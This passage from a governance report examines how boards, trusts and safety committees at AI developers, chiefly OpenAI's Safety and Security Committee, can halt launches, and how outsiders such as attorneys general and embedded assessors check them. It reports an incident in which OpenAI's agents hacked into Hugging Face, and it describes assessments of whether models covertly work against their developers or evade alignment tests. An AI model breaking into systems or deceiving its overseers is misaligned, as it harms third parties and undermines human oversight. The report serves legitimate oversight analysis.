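The gap between 20% and 75% was the largest in any of the four groups. The researchers suggested that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods of analyzing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, a developer can't blame weak board oversight on immature science, since most of what it needs is already in use at another AI company.

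Anthropic scored 75% for its executive risk officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%. That role is part of management, however, rather than the board. The study also concluded that frameworks often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and that phrases like "may consider" let companies avoid committing to action on matters as serious as a pause.

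These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a careful board would do badly if its framework was vague, and a company with a detailed framework would do well even if it ignored it. A governance score of 20% also doesn't show how a company did on board oversight in particular. For someone designing a committee, the study's appendix is a better starting point than the totals because it gives the scores and quotations for each company.

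Some of the documents have also changed since. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four more times by July. The Trust's new right to request external reviews would probably raise Anthropic's governance score, but the weaker commitment to pause might lower its score for treating risks. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that developers who measure risk against their competitors could lower their standards together. OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

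### Choosing between a committee, a board, a trust and a council

The arrangements differ most in what happens when bad news arrives just before a launch, as in the example of the Monday release.

| Body | What it can realistically do by Monday | What it would need in order to stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Management council | Meet the same day and hold the release | A rule that the chief executive cannot overrule it without going to the board |
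| Dedicated board committee | Meet on Friday and order a halt | Direct notice of the news, a power to halt in its own right, and protection from being overruled the same week |
| Full board | Hold an emergency call, if enough directors are free | Notice before the launch, and a default that the model waits until the board has voted |
| Outside trust | Call the directors it elected | A direct right to hold a release, or directors willing to act on its concerns |

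A management council is the fastest and best informed, and can review every release, including minor updates. It works well as long as the chief executive wants it to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a hypothetical US government project, recommended that technical staff as well as leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause. A company could adopt the same rule. If the council or a senior tester stops a launch, only the board's committee should be able to restart it over their objection.

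The full board has the most authority but is least suited to reading test results, because its members have the whole business to oversee. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a board of technical experts that could approve or reject training new models and expanding their permissions. Few companies could fill an ordinary board with technical experts alone, because they also need directors who understand finance, law and their customers.

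An outside trust is the hardest of the four arrangements for managers to capture, if it chooses its own members and they have no financial stake in the company. But it is distant from the work. If it had a direct right to delay releases, it would need its own experts and access to the test results, and would start to resemble a safety committee outside the company. Without that right, its influence depends on the directors it picked, possibly years before the launch in question.

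A dedicated committee is the best place for the power to halt a launch because it is small enough to meet at short notice and can include several members who understand the evidence. Its main weakness is that the full board can usually replace its members or overrule it. A trust could help if it elected the committee's members and had to consent to their removal, since a board majority could not then remove them during a dispute. None of the developers in the comparison is known to combine a trust and a committee in this way. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors and a safety committee that helps with oversight, while OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release but depends on a board with many dual directors.

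Having more review bodies also creates more chances for each to assume that another has checked the model. A developer that uses several should have the council review routine releases and the committee review any model at or near a risk threshold. The trust should have no role in individual launches, except to be told when the committee has been overruled.

Whichever body holds the power will hesitate to delay a launch if doing so would put the company in financial trouble. Sharma recommends that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers, and the effect on cash and staff pay. Zinner's figures allow a rough estimate for Anthropic. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. If spread evenly, these payments come to about $17 billion over 90 days,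 compared with the roughly $117 billion the company expected to keep from its share sales. Its existing models would also keep earning money. Anthropic could afford a three-month delay to one model, so its directors would struggle to argue that the delay threatened the company's survival.

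## Checking the committee from outside the company

A safety committee discusses unreleased models, security flaws and disagreements with managers, so it has good reasons to meet in private. Outsiders have to judge it from what the company publishes and what courts, regulators and assessors reveal. At OpenAI, most of that material is about models and safeguards, and little of it mentions the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

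| Channel | What it can reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general | Whether the company kept its promises to the state | What officials learn, unless they announce it or sue |
| Required public reports | Whether the company published what it had to | The committee's part, which the company may leave out |
| System cards | Test results and known weaknesses at launch | Whether the committee saw them in time |
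| Court testimony | Answers under oath | Anything the lawyers don't ask about |
| Securities filings | Legal powers, contracts and board committees | Decisions on particular models |
| Outside assessors | Problems that the company missed or played down | How the committee responded |

### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the strongest rights of any outsiders. Under the restructuring agreements, the leaders of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. Both offices can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, which is useful because few state lawyers can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was done well.

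Officials could use these meetings to ask how often the committee has met, or whether managers have refused any of its requests. But Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often the meetings with officials take place or what they cover. Investigations can be confidential too. After a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law in February 2026, the California office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its silence is not evidence that OpenAI is complying.

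California was more open after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and then served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Bonta sued in November, claiming that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and accusing OpenAI of making agents without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring" (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said that the concessions he secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

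The lawsuit could reveal more about the committee than the meetings have. The state's lawyers may ask which directors knew about the early warnings, and some of the answers may become public. But that could take years, and OpenAI might settle before anyone testifies. Meanwhile, its leaders may be less frank in meetings with an office that is suing them.

Other authorities are investigating OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general are investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection. A group of states also wrote to the company about the Hugging Face attack in August (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, the Federal Trade Commission in October demanded documents about its safety incidents and safeguards.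 These inquiries may turn up useful records, but of these authorities, only California and Delaware have a role in enforcing the committee's powers.

### Published reports, filings and testimony

California's AI safety law lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, but the law lets outsiders compare what the company promised to publish with what it published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra releases. OpenAI had disputed a February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and said it believed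 it was complying with the law.

An outsider can discover a missing report this way but can't tell whether the committee asked for it. Similarly, a system card, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, can show what the committee should have asked about, but not whether it did.

A prospectus would be more useful for understanding the committee's legal powers. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, which lets the securities regulator review a draft before investors can see it. The company must publish a version before it sells shares to the public.

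The only public count of the committee's formal delays, two as of May 2026, comes from court testimony in a billionaire's lawsuit against the company about something else. Outsiders can't rely on such lawsuits for regular updates. A regulator or legislature could instead question the committee's chair under oath once a year, in private when the answers would expose a security flaw.

### The September 2026 compliance review

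The most thorough outside check so far is Not For Private Gain's review from September 2026. Its five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI. They compared each of OpenAI's commitments in the restructuring agreements with public information such as court transcripts, company posts and news reports, and rated the company's compliance.

The authors had campaigned against the restructuring, so they are not neutral. In the review they called it "a major loss for the public", although in Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement they had considered the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. Their ratings are fairly restrained. Of the 20, none is a plain "noncompliant", three are "potentially noncompliant" and five are "compliant". The largest group, eight, is "presumed compliant", which mostly means that the authors had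 seen no sign of a breach. If a committee meets in private, OpenAI could break a promise to it without any public sign.

Eight of the ratings bear on the SSC.

| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 | Main reason | Change by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents | California sued over the attack; no ruling known |
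| The SSC oversees safety and has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | The committee exists, but the contract is secret | None known |
| The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe the company's | Presumed compliant | Zico Kolter is still chair | None known |
| The SSC can require safety measures, including a halt | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays | None known |
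| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No visible staff for oversight | None known |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined | Nobody named yet | Met on September 9, when Paul Christiano joined |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | Not yet due | No report found |
| Leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | No public information | None known |

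Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of the company, counts the second-director requirement as met, though it calls the appointment "the bare minimum".

The rating on the mission-only duty is harder to defend. The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but a company can have a serious accident even if no director put profit ahead of safety. The authors seem to have recognized this, since they wrote only that the incidents "call into question" whether the company was giving safety enough priority.

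The review also listed eight topics for OpenAI to cover in its first mission report. Four are mainly about the SSC: which decisions count as safety and security, when the committee has used its authority, what resources it has, and how managers told it about incidents. The authors wanted figures for staff and funding so that readers could compare them from year to year.

The other requests are broader. The authors asked how dual directors handle conflicts between their two boards, whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, which company directors count as independent, and whether the Foundation would keep its control after a share offering. They also asked how OpenAI would carry out its Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. OpenAI isn't known to have answered the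 review point by point.

### The annual mission report

OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so its first yearly report on the mission was due around late October 2026. It does not appear to have published one by early December, so there is apparently no official account of the SSC's first year under the agreements. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" allows it to wait until the end of the calendar year, but it isn't known to have explained the timing.

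In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* reported the value of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025 and about $41 million in grants that year. These figures cover the Foundation's finances and do not replace the company's report on its mission.

Even when the report is published, it may not mention the committee. Ebrahim (2026), of Tufts University, pointed out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh the company's different interests and what to report. OpenAI Group could fill its report with medical research and free access to ChatGPT and still say it had described progress toward the mission. The SSC should write its own chapter of the report, and managers should be able to remove only information whose publication would create a security risk or break a legal duty of confidentiality.

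### The embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organizations whose staff will examine OpenAI's safety work from inside the company. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Right to publish | Known route to the SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after any redactions | Not known |
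| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses | Not known |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information | Not known |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | A report on released models only, after any redactions | Sends its full findings and can raise disputes |

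Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest description of a link to the committee. The SSC will get the complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, and the dispute can then go to executives and the SSC. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also contact the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for all four assessors cover oversight and dispute resolution, so the other three may have a similar route to the committee.

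This arrangement gives committee members evidence that managers haven't summarized for them. It matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but cannot publish results about it. If Transluce found that the model posed a danger like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, the SSC would learn of it but the public would not, so outsiders would have to trust the committee to act.

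OpenAI still controls much of the work. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined. Its six-week pilot was due to start in early December, so it should end around mid-January 2027.

Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affected its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo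 can establish it independently.

Goodfire's role is less like an audit because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought it looked "a lot like" contract work, though he welcomed the extra help.

#### How much access they have

In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots offer less, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

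If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who believes that managers kept a bad test result from the SSC may well not come forward on those terms.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak was one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed by October.

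Delayed publication also limits outside checks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, but the public may then learn of a problem only after a launch. The SSC should receive such findings immediately.

None of the four has a published assignment to assess the committee itself. They may discover that a safeguard is weak, but someone else will have to find out what the SSC knew and did about it.

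### A disclosure checklist

A committee can let outsiders judge its work without describing an unreleased model or an unfixed security hole. These six disclosures would give outsiders most of the information they need.

| Disclosure | What it helps an outsider judge | Does OpenAI provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of formal delays, and their length in days | Whether the committee uses its power | Partly: Kolter gave the number in court, but not the lengths |
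| Conditions for ending each delay, and whether the company met them | Whether delays lead to repairs | No |
| Meetings held and releases reviewed | Whether the committee examines launches regularly | No |
| Staff and budget under the committee's control | Whether it can check what managers tell it | No |
| Requests for information that managers refused or answered late | Whether managers cooperate | No: Kolter mentioned requests that delayed models, but no refusals or total |
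| Decisions that the full board overruled | Whether the committee has the last word in practice | No |

All of this could fit into a short yearly statement from which an attacker would learn almost nothing. For example, a committee might report that it met 16 times, reviewed 12 releases and delayed two of them, for 9 and 24 days. It could add that the company met the conditions in both cases, that managers answered three of its 40 requests late, that it had six staff of its own, and that the board had not overruled any of its decisions.

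Managers could keep the number of refusals at zero by sending useless answers, so the committee should decide what counts as a refusal. Someone outside the company should also compare the published figures with the minutes. At OpenAI, the attorneys general are well placed to do this because they already meet regularly with its leaders and can bill the Foundation for expert help.
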